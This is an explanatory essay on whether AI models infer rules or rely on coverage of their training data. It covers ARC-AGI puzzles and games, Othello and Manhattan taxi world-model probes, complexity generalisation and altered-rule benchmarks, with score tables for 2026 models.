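François Chollet introduced the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 as a test that nobody could pass by memorising. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the official scores come from puzzles that developers have not seen.

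*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, explains how a model could still succeed through coverage. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, keep the solutions that a checker confirms, train the model on them and repeat. After millions of puzzles, a hidden test puzzle is likely to closely resemble some in the training data. The foundation believes this has happened with the first two versions of the test, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta while solving a puzzle. ARC-AGI uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt neither gave the colours nor named the test. This shows that the model knew the format, but it doesn't show how many similar puzzles the model had trained on.

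Pretraining also changes which rules are simple for a model, much as it led TimesFM to continue a polynomial as if it were a sine. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes CompressARC, which relies on a preference for simplicity without any pretraining. For each puzzle, it trains a new network of 76,000 parameters on that puzzle alone, minimising description length. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 4% in the harder ARC-AGI-2. By November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 had reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Some of the difference comes from longer reasoning, but much of it presumably comes from knowledge gained in pretraining, which makes the right rule more accessible in the sense of Ebtekar and colleagues.

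### Board positions and legal moves

Researchers can avoid the problem of unknown training data by training a language-model architecture on data from a small world with known rules. Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs, is the best-known example. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on sequences of moves, without showing it the board or the rules, and then decoded the board position from the network's internal activity.

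Vafa and colleagues (2025) applied the inductive bias probe to Othello models and found that the models generalised more according to which moves were legal next than according to the board itself. So even when the board can be decoded from a network, the network may not rely on it when learning something new. Two different boards can allow the same next moves, and treating them alike doesn't make a network's next prediction worse. But the network can make mistakes later, when the two games start to allow different moves.

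The share of a model's moves that are legal is a weak test of whether it has a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. In more than 99% of positions, no column is full, so a model that picks one of the seven columns at random, without using any information about the board, is certain to make a legal move.

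"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" (Vafa et al., 2024) proposes two tests that are stricter than checking whether a model's next move is legal. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, the model should accept the same continuations after both. If the positions differ, it should recognise continuations that are legal in one and illegal in the other. The paper also reports an experiment that forced Othello models to make unexpected moves. A model trained on artificially generated games kept playing legally, while one trained on championship games did not, presumably because good players never reach most of the possible positions.

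### A street map inside a taxi model

In the main experiment of the 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections. The models learned to predict the next turn from the origin, the destination and the turns so far, and their predictions were valid nearly 100% of the time. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the outputs, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. The models' route planning also broke down when they were forced to take detours. The researchers concluded that the models were very far from recovering the true map.

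Small error rates add up over a ride. If each turn has a 99% chance of being valid, independently of the others, a ride of 32 turns has only a 72% chance of being entirely valid. An occasional invalid turn could mean that the model has a wrong map, or that it has a good map but sometimes tracks its position on it incorrectly.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the most accurate of these models, which was trained on random walks, and found a good map inside it. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy from the model's activity whether the taxi was there. They could also "teleport" the taxi by editing this activity so that it represented an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the model then chose the turn that led from the new position to the destination in at least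 one trial.

The evidence for streets is a little weaker. When the researchers inserted an intersection's representation and then gave the model a move, the correct next intersection responded most strongly for 76.6% of streets and was among the five strongest for 93.3%. Their description of the map as "highly faithful" fits the intersections better than the streets between them.

One analysis traces the illegal moves to interference. The model stores thousands of intersections in a space of a few hundred dimensions, so their representations overlap. If the signal for the taxi's position weakens, the signal for another intersection can become stronger, and the model may choose a turn that is legal only there. The position signal was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. This was true of 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides and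 5.4% in the test used to reconstruct the map. Forced detours also push the taxi into such positions, and 25.6% of rides with forced detours included an illegal move. In the map test, removing the noise from the position signal reduced the probability of illegal moves by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar representations in the taxi model, so many of these mix-ups are harmless. This grouping limits the harm from a weak position signal. The Othello models also grouped positions by their legal moves, though there it looked like a failure to learn the board.

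Beckmann and colleagues analysed one model in detail, and models trained on less varied routes may have worse maps. Their result still matters for extrapolation because this model failed even though it had recovered most of the generating process. Its mechanism for tracking the taxi's position did not work on the unfamiliar combination of a long ride and a distant destination, even though every intersection was familiar.

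### More complex solutions and altered rules

A familiar-looking input can require an unfamiliar amount of reasoning. In *Bridging Reasoning to Learning* (2025), Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues define complexity OOD generalisation as staying accurate on problems whose simplest solution is more complex than that of any training example. For instance, a model might learn Roman numerals from I, V and XX and then have to read LXXXIX. This differs from length generalisation because a short logic puzzle may require much more reasoning than a long row of identical letters.

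They argue that more data cannot solve the problem, because one can always construct a harder instance. This is true of any finite dataset, but a model can be useful without handling every instance. A model that writes out its steps may also produce longer solutions than any it trained on. The definition is also hard to apply to commercial models, because outsiders don't know how complex the solutions in the training data were.

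Older language models often did worse on hard versions of a problem than their results on easy versions suggested. Samiei and colleagues cite several studies that found this, including those by Mirzadeh and colleagues and Shojaee and colleagues, and suspect that exposure to similar problems had inflated the easy scores. On SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 questions that includes trick questions, nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. The benchmark's makers once reported that this beat every model, the best being Claude Fable at 81.9%, but they have since crossed that claim out.

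Changing the rule is a more direct test of whether a model applies it or repeats familiar answers. In base 9, for example, 27 + 35 is 63 instead of the usual 62, so memorised sums give the wrong answer. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) includes 32 questions that require a model to manipulate symbols strictly by rule and ignore their usual meanings. The whole test has 544 questions that most people find easy, in families of four close variants.

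The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of these questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants. This drop could occur even if the models hadn't learned surface patterns, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

An exact rule would work on every variant, so the models don't always apply such rules correctly. But the top five could solve every family when they had several chances, so they may resemble the taxi model, which had the right information and sometimes failed to use it. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. Kelly and colleagues kept only seed questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the scores don't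 show how often models fail on easy questions in general.

### Games with unknown rules

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and has to discover the goal. In later levels, the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The hidden games share few mechanics with the public ones.

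The designers used program length to check that games were different enough. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined. This test is fairly lenient. Two games whose 100-line solutions share 80 lines would still pass, because a joint program would take 120 lines, which is above the limit of 100.

Scores depend on the number of actions. A model that needs ten times as many as a typical successful human gets (1/10)², or 1%, for that level. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% overall. Later results from ARC Prize show how quickly this changed, and how little a good score on the older puzzles guaranteed:

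| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The low scores in the last column fit the idea that coverage helped with the older puzzles. However, the games also require exploration and memory, and the test set-up strongly affects the results. GPT-5.6 tripled its score just by keeping its earlier reasoning and condensing long histories, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with an adapted set-up, as Faisal notes in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Its predecessor, GPT-6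 Astra, scored up to 99.9% with such a set-up but at most 62.7% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The weights are the same in both cases, so much of the score depends on how well the model can keep track of what it has found out.

ARC Prize also reports that GPT-6 Astra invented a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the effects of controls and the steps of a plan when it played in the standard set-up, where the model carries notes from one turn to the next. When it could also run code, it wrote small programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what happened. With the adapted set-up, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, which rules out blind trial and error.

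### Rules in the notes and rules in the weights

These results are good evidence that the best models infer rules while they work. The models are unlikely to have memorised the hidden games, although training on many similar games may have helped. Outsiders can't check how many similar games the developers used.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on a public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 using an open model. The system tests guesses about a game a few actions at a time, and writes confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files. No weights are trained on the test games, so what the system learns about each game is in its files and its current context.

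This resembles Solomonoff induction a little, since the model proposes rules and drops those that the observations contradict. But the model can also collect data where it is unsure. If two rules agree on everything so far, it can try an action whose result they predict differently. The learner in the theorem of Aguilar and colleagues can't do this because it has only samples from the training range. ARC Prize also stresses that the games are deterministic, so one observation can be enough to reject a rule, while noisy outcomes could require many more. Gary Marcus, who has long argued for symbolic world models, accepts in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model builds them, but considers it unknown how robust this ability is.

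We also can't tell from good scores whether the weights hold a low-complexity account of the world. A short rule in a model's notes could come from a network that has learned a few general principles, or from one that has stored fragments of thousands of games and programs and is good at combining them. The network's size doesn't settle the question. Frieder's model has 176 billion parameters, which would take up about 66 gigabytes at three bits each. That is far more than the rules of any of these games require, but a model with a simple account of how the world works would still need space for facts. Telling the two apart would require analysing the model's internals, as researchers did with the taxi model, but they could compare that model with the true street map, and nobody has a complete map of that kind for a general language model.
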